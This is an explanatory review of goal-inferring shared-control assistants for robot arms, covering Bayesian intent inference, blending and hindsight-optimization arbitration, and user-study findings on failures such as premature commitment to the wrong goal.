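# Observed Failures of Goal-Inferring Assistants in User Studies

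## How goal-inferring assistants work and how they are tested

A goal-inferring assistant is a machine that estimates what a person is trying to do and acts on the estimate, usually without asking. Most of these assistants control robot arms, and most of the experiments test that kind. A newer group consists of language-model agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks through actions such as editing files or using websites.

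In the simplest case, a person uses a joystick to guide a robot arm to one of two cups. Software estimates from each push of the stick which cup the person wants and adds some motion toward it. If the estimate is right, the arm gets there sooner and with less work from the person, but if it is wrong, the person has to overcome a pull toward the other cup. In *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, Aronson and Short (2024) set up a similar arm and two cups of candy in a public walkway and analysed the attempts of 30 passers-by. They deliberately aimed the assistance at empty spots to see whether people would adapt to it.

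Direct teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot arm without assistance, is slow. The arm in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics* (Jain and Argall, 2018) could move in six independent ways, but its joystick had three axes. With such a joystick, a person has to steer a few directions at a time and switch modes to reach the others, which is known as modal control. Shared autonomy is meant to make this easier by having the person's commands and an automatic controller together determine what the robot does. *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) divided the problem into predicting what the user intends and arbitrating between that prediction and the user's input. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) still describes the typical system in nearly those terms,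 with a step between the two in which the robot works out its own command.

### From a push of the stick to a moving arm

The software needs a list of possible goals before it can infer the user's goal. For the cups, the list has two entries. Jain and Argall assumed a finite set of goals that the user and robot both know when the task starts. A designer usually fixes the list in advance, for instance as the positions of all nearby objects. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead have a language model propose goals such as "open the oven" as the scene changes, though the software still chooses among the goals on its list at that moment.

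Next comes a model of how people act toward each goal. The usual one is

p(u | g) ∝ exp(β Q_g(u))

Here u is a command, such as a push to the left, and g is a goal. The left side is the probability that a person who wants g gives the command u. Q_g(u) is a score for how good it is to give that command now and then steer as well as possible the rest of the way to g. The score also depends on where the arm is, which the notation leaves out. The exponential turns scores into positive numbers, and the sign ∝, "proportional to", means that these numbers must still be divided by their total over all possible commands so that the probabilities sum to one. β sets how closely the model expects people to follow the scores. At β = 0, the model expects people to push at random, so their pushes carry no information about the goal. As β grows without limit, the model expects the best command every time.

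Researchers define Q in different ways. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) score a command by how much closer it brings the arm to the goal, minus a penalty for effort. Jain and Argall compare the direction of the user's push with the direction an autonomous controller would take toward the same goal, and Fu and colleagues do much the same.

Bayes' rule then turns the model around, from the probability of a command given a goal to the probability of a goal given the commands:

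p(g | u₁, …, uₜ) ∝ p(uₜ | g) × p(g | u₁, …, uₜ₋₁)

The left side is the belief that g is the goal, given everything the person has done up to and including the latest command, uₜ. On the right, the first factor is how well g predicts uₜ, and the second is the belief in g just before uₜ. As before, we divide by a total, this time the sum of this product over all the goals on the list.

If the two cups are equally likely at the start, the odds that the person wants the left one are 1 to 1. If each push is twice as likely from someone who wants the left cup as from someone who wants the right, each push doubles those odds. After three pushes they are 8 to 1, a probability of 8/9, or about 0.89.

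The "twice as likely" figure depends on β as well as on the push. If the two goals have the same dividing total, the ratio for a single push is exp(β × (Q_left(u) − Q_right(u))). Doubling β makes each push count 4 to 1, so the same three pushes give 64 to 1, a probability of about 0.98. Jain and Argall fitted their β to data from a pilot experiment, which is one way to base the value on evidence, but every report that an assistant was "confident" depends on some choice of this kind. The rule also counts each reading of the joystick as new evidence, so someone who holds the stick to the left for a second produces many readings from what was arguably one decision. Fu and colleagues cap the probability of any goal at 0.95 to keep the belief from getting too close to certainty.

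Once the software has estimated how likely each goal is, it computes an assisting action. Many systems choose the motion that an autonomous controller would make toward the most likely goal. Others, such as those using hindsight optimization, hedge by choosing actions that help on average across the goals still considered possible.

The last step is arbitration, the rule that sets how much of the motion comes from each party. The commonest rule in this literature is blending, a weighted average:

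motion = (1 − α) × user + α × robot

The weight α runs from 0, where the person has direct control, to 1, where the robot has full control. Suppose the robot wrongly infers that the person wants the left cup and commands full speed left, while the person commands full speed right. If α is 0.7, the weighted commands are 0.7 left and 0.3 right, so the arm moves left at 40 percent of full speed, against the person's input. If α is 0.1, the arm moves right at 80 percent of full speed despite the same wrong estimate.

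Designers therefore tend to tie α to the belief. In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) concluded from a user study that good arbitration depends on both the robot's confidence and the particular user. Later systems have mostly adjusted for confidence and not for the user, and their rules vary enough that two assistants with identical beliefs can feel entirely different to use. Jain and Argall measured confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely goals. They gave no help while the gap was 0.3 or less, raised α as the gap widened, and held it at 0.7 once the gap passed 0.9. In the cup example, one push produces a gap of 0.33, which is enough for help to begin, and α reaches 0.7 on the fifth push. Fu and colleagues wait until one goal has a probability above 0.8, which takes three pushes in the example, and then set α to only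 0.1 so that the person can always override the robot.

Authors disagree on whether the weight measures the robot's share or the user's. Jain and Argall use α for the robot's share, as do Fu and colleagues and *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026). Chen and colleagues use β for the robot's share, but Liu and colleagues use it for the user's. Aronson and Short use γ for the user's share. A weight of 0.7 can therefore describe an arm that mostly obeys its user or one that mostly does not. β can also stand for the parameter in the model of the user instead of a weight. From here on, α always means the robot's share.

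The standard pipeline these formulas describe does not tell the person what the software believes about their goal. In *A Review of Intent Detection, Arbitration, and Communication Aspects of Shared Control*, Losey, McDonald and colleagues (2018) count feedback to the user as a basic part of shared control, alongside detecting intent and arbitrating. Chen and colleagues observe that the blended command goes straight to the motors, and the person has to work out from the arm's movement what the software has inferred.

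### What the pipeline takes for granted

The pipeline depends on the assumptions that the person's goal is on the list of possible goals, that the goal stays fixed, and that the person steers as they would without help.

Suppose the person wants a spoon lying between the two cups, but only the cups are listed as goals. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed goals, so a few pushes that happen to lean left will make the assistant confident that the person wants the left cup. Fu and colleagues add a guard that withholds help when the user's push points away from the motion that every listed goal would call for. This catches gross mismatches, but a push toward the spoon partly matches the motion toward each cup, so it would get past the guard.

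An assistant can also be hard to redirect when the user changes their mind. After three pushes for the left cup, the odds are 8 to 1 in its favor, so three equally strong pushes for the right cup only bring them back to even, and it takes a fourth to tip them. In *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, Aronson and Short (2024) derived the general result that the effort a person needs to redirect the assistant grows in proportion to the effort already spent on the first goal. A simple remedy can be to allow for a change of goal in the model, as Jain and Argall did by including a 10 percent chance at every step that the user had switched.

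The assumption about steering is the least obvious. The model p(u | g) describes how someone drives an unassisted arm, but the person at the joystick is driving an assisted one and can see that it behaves differently. Aronson and Short call this assumption stationarity, and they tested it in their first experiment with a computer game. Twenty-four people used arrow keys to steer a spiked ball into drifting bubbles. The ball moved too fast to control well without help. Each person played one round with direct control, one with an equal blend, and one in which the software did all the moving and the key presses affected only its estimate of which bubble the player wanted.

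People changed direction most under direct control, less with the blend, and least in the last round, and all of these differences were statistically significant. Participants' own descriptions fit this pattern. Ten responses about the blend described aiming in a general direction and leaving the rest to the machine, compared with three about direct control. Ten responses about the last round described pressing keys more or less at random, though the updating rule treats even random presses as evidence about the player's goal.

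Aronson and Short draw the same conclusion from the cup experiment. With assistance pulling toward empty spots, people still grasped a cup in 42 of the first 120 trials, and everyone succeeded at least once in eight tries. They argue that someone who steered as if the assistance were absent could not have done this. This argument seems weaker than the one from the game, because a person who keeps watching the arm and pushing it back toward the cup would also succeed some of the time, and people steer that way without assistance too. The cup experiment had no unassisted round for comparison. One participant reported moving the arm about at first just to learn how it responded, which had not come up in the game. The model cannot represent movements like these, which have no goal behind them.

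Designers still make this assumption. Liu and colleagues (2026) score a command by where it alone would move the arm, without accounting for what the robot adds.

### What user studies measure

The obvious measures are how long a task takes and whether the person finishes it. Fu and colleagues counted a trial as a success if the user completed the task within 90 seconds. They also measured input, the share of the time the user spent moving the joystick or pressing buttons. Their assistant and direct teleoperation had about the same success rates and completion times, but people with the assistant spent less of that time steering, a benefit that a study measuring only completion time would have missed.

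User input is an ambiguous measure on its own, because a person may let go of the stick out of trust or resignation. Researchers therefore also ask participants about their experience. *Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, 2026), a review of 195 papers from 2020 to 2024, found that the most common instrument is the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about how demanding the work felt. Other questions concern the sense of agency, which is the experience of causing and controlling what happens, and many studies end by asking which version the person would choose. The answers do not always match performance. In the bubble game, people scored highest when the software did all the moving, but that was also the round in which they said that the system disregarded them.

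Fewer studies check the inference itself. Jain and Argall wrote in 2018 that researchers seldom made it the main focus of an evaluation. They measured how often the software was both confident and right, how much probability it assigned to the true goal, and how soon it began to help. They also asked their 12 participants to watch recorded arm movements and name the goal. The participants found this hard, and the best algorithm was right more often than they were, but they were more willing to say they were unsure. That willingness is useful in an assistant, since Jain and Argall held that help toward the wrong goal is often worse than no help. Some more recent studies record the software's guesses. Fu and colleagues, for example, report how often two of their systems identified the goal correctly.

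### Comparing versions, with few people

In a within-subject study, each participant uses every version of the assistant, while in a between-subject study, each uses only one and the researchers compare groups. Most of the experiments described so far are within-subject, and the cup study suggests why. In their first four attempts, with identical settings, seven of the 30 participants never got a cup and five got at least three. If researchers split such people into two small groups, chance differences between the groups could easily hide the assistant's effect. Comparing each person's results across versions removes most of this variation.

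The drawback of a within-subject study is that earlier rounds affect later ones. People improve with practice, get tired, and carry habits over from one version to the next. Fu and colleagues therefore varied the order systematically across participants, and Belsare and colleagues randomised it within each task. Jain and Argall report that everyone in their study steered without assistance first, then with a simpler form of inference, then with the fuller one. Completion times fell at each stage. Better assistance would produce that pattern, but so would practice, and there is no way to tell from this design how much each contributed. A between-subject study avoids the problem but needs many more people. Participants in a within-subject study can also see what the researchers are comparing, which may affect their answers. In Belsare and colleagues' study, participants knew which version they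 were using.

Studies seldom have many participants. Of the 195 papers in Hagenow and colleagues' review, 41 had fewer than two participants, which typically means no formal user study, and the median among the rest was 10. Suppose that 7 out of 10 participants prefer an assistant to direct teleoperation. The standard 95 percent confidence interval for the share of all users who would prefer it then runs from about 35 to 93 percent, so it is unclear whether a majority would. More lopsided results give stronger evidence. In Fu and colleagues' study, 11 of 12 participants ranked the new method first, and the same calculation puts the lower limit near 62 percent. At these sample sizes, a finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that no difference exists, because a study could easily miss a sizeable one.

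Small samples are especially likely to miss failures. If an assistant goes badly wrong for one user in twenty, there is about a 60 percent chance that it won't happen to anyone in a study of ten people. The choice of participants also matters. Jain and Argall's participants were able-bodied, although the intended users of such arms have motor impairments, and Fu and colleagues' participants came from a campus and had an average age of 22. A student who finds the assistance annoying can put up with direct teleoperation for an afternoon, but someone who depends on the arm to eat may weigh speed, effort and control quite differently, and these samples give little indication of how.

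Even a large, well-balanced study may not show why an assistant failed. Suppose one robot arm moves toward the wrong cup until its user drags it back, and another moves toward the right cup so abruptly that its user resists all the way. Both trials are slow, so completion time alone can't distinguish the two failures. To separate them, a study has to examine the assistant's belief about the goal as well as the outcome, or tell the assistant the true goal and check whether the problem persists. An inference error is a failure that would disappear if the assistant knew the user's goal, while an interaction-design error would remain because of how the help is timed, combined with the user's input, shown or imposed.

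## Committing too early to the wrong goal

Premature commitment is acting for one goal before the evidence justifies it, which does harm when the goal is wrong. Suppose an assistant gives the left cup a probability of 0.6 when the person wants the right one. If it waits, or adds only a slight pull to the left, the person may never notice, and a few more pushes to the right will correct the estimate. The wrong guess becomes harmful when the assistant acts as though the goal were certain.

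The harm from committing early to the wrong goal depends on how confident the assistant is and how much control it takes. A more confident assistant needs more contrary evidence from the person before it switches goals. Until it switches, its share of control, α, affects how the arm moves. If the arm blends their commands and both command full speed in opposite directions, the person cannot even hold it still once α passes 0.5.

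An assistant can commit to the wrong goal without committing too early. Even if its beliefs are well calibrated, it will be wrong one time in ten when it acts on a belief of 0.9, and helping at that point may be the best available policy. Predict-then-act designs, which wait until one goal is likely enough and then assist toward that goal alone, are the most exposed to committing too early. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) described much of the earlier work in the field as following this pattern.

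### Timid and aggressive help

*Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) reports the best-known experiment on the subject. Eight students steered HERB, a two-armed robot on a wheeled base, by moving their own arms while a tracking system followed their bodies. The table always held two objects, and the student always had to grasp the farther one. *Teleoperation with Intelligent and Customizable Interfaces* (Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee, 2013) gives a longer account of the same study.

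The researchers could stage errors because they asked students for the farther object. In the "right" trials they gave the robot the correct target. In the "wrong" trials the robot predicted that the target was whichever object was closest to the student's current arm pose, so its prediction was wrong until the arm came closer to the correct object. In easy tasks the target was within comfortable reach, and in hard tasks it was at the limit of what the interface could reach.

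The robot assisted in two modes. In the timid mode, its share of control rose with its confidence but levelled off before it had full control. In the aggressive mode, it took over as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. Each student did three practice pickups without assistance, then went through all eight combinations of mode, difficulty and correctness once.

Trials took about 28 seconds on average. They took 30.1 seconds longer when the assistant had the wrong target, 22.9 seconds longer when the task was hard, and 19.4 seconds longer in the aggressive mode than in the timid one. All three differences were statistically significant. The interaction between mode and correctness was also significant, with aggressive help especially slow when the target was wrong. But on hard tasks with the right target, all eight students were faster in the aggressive mode.

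The 19.4 seconds could mislead, because half of the trials had a wrong target and few real assistants err that often. Dragan and colleagues calculated that the aggressive mode would be faster overall if the robot were wrong in fewer than 16 percent of cases. Let p be the share of wrong targets, G the seconds that aggressive help saves over timid help when the target is right, and L the seconds it loses when the target is wrong. Aggressive help wins on average when

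p × L < (1 − p) × G

The aggressive mode broke even when it was wrong 16 percent of the time, so a wrong guess lost about five times as much time as a right guess saved. When it was wrong half the time, it lost an average of 19.4 seconds. Together, these figures imply that it saved roughly 9 seconds when right and lost roughly 48 when wrong.

The trials in which the assistant inferred the right goal served as a known-goal condition, so the extra time students took when it inferred the wrong one was due to the inference error. But the same error added very different amounts of time in the two modes because of how the designers built the modes rather than because of the inference.

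Students mostly preferred whichever mode was faster (the correlation between preference and time was 0.66). Everyone favoured aggressive help on hard tasks when the robot had the right target, and students clearly preferred timid help when it had the wrong one. On easy tasks with the right target they split evenly, and some chose the timid mode even though it was slightly slower because they felt more in control. Their reactions were sometimes stronger than the difference in times would suggest. Some students said that they did not trust the aggressive mode once they had seen the robot make a mistake, and that they could not tell from its motion whether it was right. Others followed the robot's motion in the aggressive mode without realising that they were no longer steering.

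Eight people are enough to support some of these findings. Each student served as their own comparison, and if the two modes were equally fast on hard tasks with the right target, the chance of all eight favouring the aggressive one would be 1 in 256. The even split on easy tasks is less informative, since four out of eight is compatible with anything from about 16 to 84 percent of users. It is also unclear whether difficulty changes how much harm a wrong aggressive takeover does. The test for this gave p = 0.11, which the researchers called marginally significant and hoped a larger sample would strengthen. The only evidence for the loss of trust is students' remarks, and there is no count of how many students made them or measure of how long the distrust lasted. All eight students already knew robots or video games.

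### Why confidence runs ahead of the evidence

For simplicity, the 2012 study computed confidence from distance alone:

c = max(0, 1 − d/D)

Here d is the distance from the user's arm pose to the predicted target, and D is a cutoff beyond which confidence is zero. The formula ignores where the hand came from and where it is heading. When a hand passes close to one cup on its way to another, confidence in the wrong cup is high just as the hand is about to move past it. In *Learning from Demonstration for Real Time User Goal Prediction*, Qiao, Sakr and colleagues object that distance may have little to do with what the user intends at a given moment, and that relying on it can leave users feeling they have little control.

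Jain and Argall tried the same formula in 2018, with D set to one metre, and found nearly the opposite fault. It made no confident prediction until close to the end of most movements, so it made fewer correct confident predictions than any other method, but also the fewest wrong ones. This is probably because they required the leading goal to be well ahead of the runner-up. If a hand is 20 centimetres from one cup and 25 from the other, the formula gives confidences of 0.80 and 0.75. An assistant that acts on the higher confidence alone will take over, but one that also requires a large gap will wait, because the gap is only 0.05. Distance is a poor measure of intent in both cases, but it leads to premature commitment only if the designer treats closeness to one object as evidence against the others.

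An assistant that infers the goal from the whole path instead of the current position can still commit too early to the wrong goal. In Jain and Argall's comparison, the method that scored the history of the movement began to help earliest, but when users changed their goal partway, it often assigned high probability to the wrong one.

A user's early commands can fit several goals. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assistive Teleoperation*, observed that some users head straight for the target while others move along one dimension at a time. A user who begins by moving the arm forward may not yet have indicated whether the target is to the left or right. *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (2021) gives the example of a user who wants to open a drawer that lies in the same direction as a notepad. The robot commits to the notepad, and the user and robot end in deadlock, though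 in this case the robot's list of possible goals did not include the drawer.

Bayesian updating can turn very weak evidence of this sort into near certainty because it counts every joystick reading as new evidence. Suppose the two cups lie 10 degrees to either side of straight ahead, and the software scores each push by the cosine of the angle between the push and the direction of the cup, with β = 5. A push that leans 5 degrees to the left is then only 1.16 times as likely from someone who wants the left cup as from someone who wants the right one. If the person's hand keeps that lean for 20 readings, which may take a second, the odds reach about 20 to 1 and the belief that they want the left cup passes 0.95, even if the lean is only a habit of the wrist.

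A newer remedy is to check whether the guess is stable before acting on it. *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to infer what the operator of a mobile robot is trying to do. When someone starts to rotate the robot's base in a furnished room, the target could be any piece of furniture. CASPER therefore runs the model several times in parallel and offers help only if enough of the runs agree. It then asks the user to confirm before taking over. In recorded examples, it withheld a guess after 40 time steps, when the gripper could still have been heading for a basket or a bag, and identified the right goal by step 100. Without the agreement check, a larger share of its predictions were false at every length of history tested.

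Agreement between runs of one model shows that the model is consistent, not that it is right. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) points out that the top-ranked guess of such models often switches back and forth, and that good accuracy does not show that a model's confidence is calibrated. When Fu and colleagues used CASPER as a comparison in 2026, it often inferred the wrong task. Their 12 participants had to override it until it found the correct one, and complained that it "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal." Fu and colleagues ran CASPER on a different model and other tasks than its developers had, and each team was testing its own method against rivals, so neither team's result settles how well the agreement check works. Because CASPER asked before acting, its wrong guesses at least caused interruptions instead of unwanted movements.

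### Trapped at the wrong goal

Sometimes the user notices the mistake but has no way to correct it. *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (Jeon, Losey and Sadigh, 2020) describes an eating assistant whose joystick controls change with the robot's belief about the user's goal. The user doesn't have to switch modes, because software trained on demonstrations translates each push of a two-axis joystick into a movement of the whole seven-jointed arm. While the robot is unsure of the goal, the pushes steer the arm toward one plate or another. Once it is confident, the same pushes adjust the fork for cutting or scooping. If it is confident about the wrong plate, the user may have no way to steer the arm to the other one.

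The robot also adds a motion of its own toward each goal, weighted by its belief in that goal. When nearly all the belief is on a wrong plate at position w, the robot's motion from position s is w − s. With equal weights the arm stops where the two contributions cancel:

user + (w − s) = 0, so s = w + user

The arm stops at a distance from the wrong plate equal to the largest motion the user can command away from it. If the software no longer offers such a motion, the distance is zero and the user is stuck. Jeon and colleagues proved a more general version, in which the arm settles inside a region around the goal and the region shrinks as confidence in that goal grows. The guarantee that makes the help dependable also applies when the software has inferred the wrong goal, so the user is then held near it.

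Their remedy changes how they train the software. For every arm position and belief, they compute p(g), the share of possible joystick inputs that move the arm toward goal g. Training then minimises

(error in reproducing the demonstrations)² + λ Σ p(g) log p(g)

The sum is the negative of the entropy, a measure of how evenly the inputs are spread over the goals. With two cups, it equals 0 if every input leads to the same cup and about −0.69 if half lead to each. Training therefore favours keeping both cups reachable, and λ sets how much accuracy in copying the demonstrations to give up for this. The term keeps the user able to steer to the other cup when the robot's belief about the goal is wrong, but it does not make that belief more accurate.

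Jeon and colleagues tested this on simulated users who had to reach one of two coffee cups with a single left–right input. They headed for one cup, then switched to the other after three, six or nine time steps. The later they switched, the harder it was to get away from the first cup without the entropy term, but they could redirect the arm when it was included. The term also helped simulated users whose inputs were random at first and improved over time, since they could undo their early mistakes. The users who switched cups chose nearly perfect inputs as soon as they changed their minds, which a frustrated person may not do.

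The study with real people did not test the remedy, because it did not compare versions with and without the entropy term. Ten able-bodied students prepared two dishes with the arm, using either ordinary joystick control or the learned inputs, each with and without shared autonomy. They finished fastest with the learned inputs and shared autonomy together. The researchers measured accuracy as the arm's distance from the nearest plate, whichever plate the person wanted, so a user trapped at the wrong plate would still have scored well.

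### Whether wrong help is worse than no help

Jain and Argall's experiment did not isolate their claim that help toward the wrong goal is often worse than none, and authors seldom spell out the reasoning behind it. The argument seems to need four premises:

1. Without help, the person would reach the goal at a tolerable cost.
2. Help toward another goal takes the arm somewhere the person has to bring it back from.
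3. The person loses more time noticing the error and finding out whether the assistant has dropped it.
4. Nothing useful that the wrong help does along the way makes up for these losses.

The premise about bringing the arm back depends on the layout. When two objects lie in the same direction, moving toward one also brings the arm closer to the other, so a wrong guess does no harm until the paths diverge. The students complained in 2012 that they could not tell whether the robot was right, which supports the premise about lost time. Some harm also lasts beyond the trial. A user who has stopped trusting the assistant may resist it when it is right. Dragan and Srinivasa also warn that aggressive help toward a wrong goal spoils the data a robot could use to learn a user's habits, because the recorded path shows the user fighting the error.

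Their experiment cannot confirm this conclusion, because it compared wrong timid help with wrong aggressive help, and the only unassisted trials were the practice pickups. The CASPER study comes closer to testing it. Its 13 participants completed 76 percent of tasks by direct teleoperation, 40 percent with an assistant that inferred the target from proximity, 45 percent with a distance-based version of Jain and Argall's method, and 89 percent with CASPER itself. All three assistants used the same library of automatic skills, so the gap between them most likely came from how they chose the target. In one example, a distance-based method chose to pour pasta into a box of sweetener because the gripper had moved nearer to it than to the pan. The figures mix right and wrong help, and some failures came from clumsy execution, but they show that an assistant can be wrong often enough to leave people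 worse off than with no assistant.

The assumption that the person would manage alone is weaker on hard tasks. Someone who cannot line up a grasp at the edge of the arm's reach may fail without help, so even rough or occasionally mistaken help could be worth having. In Jeon and colleagues' simulations on the real arm, the most precise users took 30 percent longer without shared autonomy, and the least precise took 45 percent longer. An assistant can also be wrong more often and still save time overall if its correct help saves more time. In the 2012 figures, aggressive help saved 9 seconds when right and lost 48 when wrong, so it broke even at 16 percent errors. If it had saved 30 seconds when right, it would have broken even at 38 percent.

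The case for assistance on hard tasks mostly concerns imperfect help toward the right object, not help toward the wrong one. In the 2012 study, correct help was more valuable on hard tasks, but even on these tasks the aggressive mode was slower than the timid one when the target was wrong. The study did not measure whether weak help toward the wrong object is better than no help on a hard task.

Dragan and colleagues concluded that a robot should take less control when it is unsure and more when the task is hard. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) includes an analysis in which the best level of assistance likewise falls with uncertainty about the goal and rises as the constraints around the arm become more severe. These rules conflict when the assistant is unsure of the goal and the person is working in a tight space. An assistant that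 must pick one goal then risks either wrongly taking over or leaving the person to struggle, unless it can help with the part of the movement that the likely goals share.

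## Hedging between several possible goals

A robot arm reaching for either of two cups usually starts the same way, moving forward and turning its gripper before the paths separate. An assistant can help with this shared part of the movement without knowing which cup the person wants. It treats the goal as hidden and chooses the action with the lowest expected remaining cost across the goals it still considers possible. Kris Hauser built a system like this in 2013 for costs that grow with squared distance. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* gave a more general version in 2015, which Javdani, Admoni and colleagues tested on feeding and gift wrapping in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017).

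### The rule and what it leaves out

If the assistant knew the goal was g, it could compute J_g(x), the lowest cost of finishing from arm position x. For a simple reach, this might be the distance left to travel. The assistant would then take the step that lowered this cost most.

With the goal hidden, the assistant faces a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a decision problem in which it cannot see part of the situation and has to act on probabilities. It needs a single policy, meaning a plan for responding to whatever the person does, that works well on average across the goals. From a belief b, the lowest expected cost it can achieve is

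V(b) = min over policies of Σ b(g) × (cost of the policy if the goal is g)

Finding that policy is intractable for an arm that moves continuously. Hindsight optimization, which some researchers call QMDP, swaps the order of the minimum and the average:

V_H(b) = Σ b(g) × min over policies of (cost of the policy if the goal is g) = Σ b(g) × J_g(x)

The minimum now sits inside the sum, so the assistant may use a different plan for each goal, as if it could look back and see which goal was right. A plan made with that knowledge never costs more than one made without it, so V_H is never higher than V. The rule for acting is to choose the action a that minimises

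Σ b(g) × [c(a) + J_g(x after a)]

where c(a) is the cost of the action itself. The Q in QMDP stands for the quantity in brackets. It is a cost here, whereas the Q in the model of the user was a score.

This rule would be optimal if the assistant were certain to learn the goal right after its next step. It therefore assigns no value to what an action would reveal about the person's goal.

Javdani and colleagues' implementation calculated J_g as if the person would stop steering and leave the robot to finish, and it updated the motion 50 times a second. Far from the goals, the robot's motion is then an average of the motions toward each goal, weighted by its belief in each goal. The person's command is added to this motion in full rather than averaged with it.

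Suppose that the hand is at (0, 0), two equally likely cups stand at (−1, 2) and (1, 2), and the remaining cost is the distance to the right cup for that person. These are the distances after different steps of length 0.5:

| Step from (0, 0) | To the left cup | To the right cup | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Forward | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Straight toward the left cup | 1.74 | 1.98 | 1.86 |
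| Sideways to the left | 2.06 | 2.50 | 2.28 |

Moving forward is the best choice on average, although a correct guess would bring the hand slightly closer to the intended cup. The motions toward the two cups have equal forward parts and opposite sideways parts that cancel, so their average is forward at 89 percent of full speed. The assistant can give this much help without knowing which cup the person wants.

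At (0, 2) the hand is midway between the cups, one unit from each. A step of 0.5 to the left makes the distances 0.5 and 1.5, which still average 1, and a step forward or back makes both 1.12. No movement lowers the expected distance, so the assistant adds nothing until the person does something that makes one cup more likely. If the left cup has probability p, a half-unit step to the left reduces the expected distance by 0.5 × (2p − 1), or 0.1 when p is 0.6. The help grows in proportion to the gap between the two probabilities, much as it does in blending when the designer ties α to confidence.

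In the same layout, the rule is too optimistic. At the start it estimates the remaining distance as 2.24 units, but if the person gives no sign of which cup they want until the hand reaches (0, 2), the whole trip is 3 units. Picking a cup at random and discovering any mistake only on arrival would be worse, averaging 3.24 units.

An assistant that valued information might steer toward a place where people who want different cups would push in very different directions. Those directions are 53 degrees apart at (0, 0) and opposite at (0, 2), so here the hedged motion happens to lead to the more informative place. If one cup stood directly behind the other, the directions would be the same all the way to the first cup, and moving forward would reveal nothing about which cup the person wanted.

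Javdani and colleagues argued that the assistant need not seek information about a person's goal, because people steer throughout and so provide it anyway. They also expected people to be frustrated if a robot manoeuvred them into revealing their goal. *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) instead considers a robot working alongside someone who may switch goals, and has it choose actions that reduce its uncertainty about the current goal.

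### Three bites on a plate

For the feeding study, Javdani and colleagues recruited 23 able-bodied people aged 19 to 59. Each sat with a Kinova Mico, a commercial assistive arm, which held a fork over a plate with three bites of food. The joystick had two axes and the arm needed six, so participants switched among three modes. They said which bite they wanted, so that the researchers could score the result, and then lined up the fork above it. The robot speared and served the food itself in every trial, and the measurements cover only the lining up.

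Participants used four control methods for five trials each, in counterbalanced order and without any explanation of how they differed:

- direct teleoperation
- predict-then-act blending
- hedging by hindsight optimization
- full autonomy, in which the robot picked a bite for itself

The researchers excluded one person who had not understood the instructions, and another missed the blending trials because the robot's finger broke.

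Blending was confident enough to assist only 31 percent of the time, and its assistance took 29.4 seconds on average to begin. With hedging, people completed the whole alignment in 18.5 seconds on average, significantly faster than with blending or direct teleoperation, and they switched modes and moved the joystick less. They also speared the bite they wanted significantly more often, though the comparison with blending only just reached significance (p = 0.0498). Eight of the 22 participants never switched modes with hedging. Full autonomy was faster still, but it did not let people choose their food.

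Blending did no better than direct teleoperation on success, time or mode switches, and reduced only joystick movement. It helped so little because people first had to rotate the fork to point downward, which took several mode switches, and only then move it toward a bite. All three bites needed the same rotation, so hedging could help from the start, while blending helped only after this tedious part was over. One participant said of blending that "most of the hard work was done by me."

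The blending assistant measured confidence by distance, using the same formula as in the timid-versus-aggressive study. A better predictor might have started sooner, so the 29.4 seconds should not count entirely against predict-then-act designs. But turning the fork downward gives little evidence about which bite a person wants, so any method that had to identify the bite before helping would probably have missed most of the rotation.

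People ranked hedging significantly above blending and said they would like to use it more, even though they felt less in control with it. On average they ranked direct teleoperation above both blending and full autonomy, but those differences were not significant. The preference for hedging over blending therefore doesn't show that people wanted more automation in general.

Many participants gave little input until the fork was near all three bites and pointing the right way, and only then steered toward one. This contradicts the assumption that people steer all the time, but it did no harm here because the assistant didn't need to infer which bite they wanted before then.

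Hedging failed when the camera placed a bite slightly off its true position. If the person nudged the fork to correct the alignment, the assistant kept pulling it back to the wrong spot, though some people corrected it anyway. Telling the assistant which bite they wanted would not have fixed this, since it could identify the right bite and still have the wrong position for it. Javdani and colleagues suggested detecting when a person is struggling against the assistant and reducing the help.

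### Wrapping gifts beside a robot

The same paper reports a study in which the robot and the person had separate jobs. HERB, the two-armed robot from the timid-versus-aggressive study, had to stamp four boxes while the person tied a ribbon around each. They could not easily work on the same box at once, so the robot had to infer which box the person would take next and go to a different one. A hedging robot can start toward a box the person is unlikely to want while it is unsure which one they will take.

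The researchers recruited 28 people and excluded two for not following directions. Each person worked once with a hedging robot, once with a predict-then-act robot and once with a robot that stamped the boxes in a fixed random order. The predict-then-act robot chose a box once its confidence in the person's goal reached 50 percent, and then kept that choice.

| Measure | Fixed order | Predict-then-act | Hedging |
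|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's time | 46.4 s | 56.7 s | 64.6 s |
| Total time | 58.6 s | 60.6 s | 65.9 s |
| Trials with a collision | 12 of 26 | 8 of 26 | 0 of 26 |

A "collision" meant that the robot's hand came within 8 centimetres of the person's, whether or not they touched. The researchers dropped five more people from the distance analysis because of tracking errors. In that analysis, the predict-then-act robot spent 0.44 percent of the trial too close and the hedging robot none, a significant difference. People also stood idle for less time with hedging than with the fixed order (0.46 seconds against 1.62), but idle time did not differ significantly between hedging and predict-then-act.

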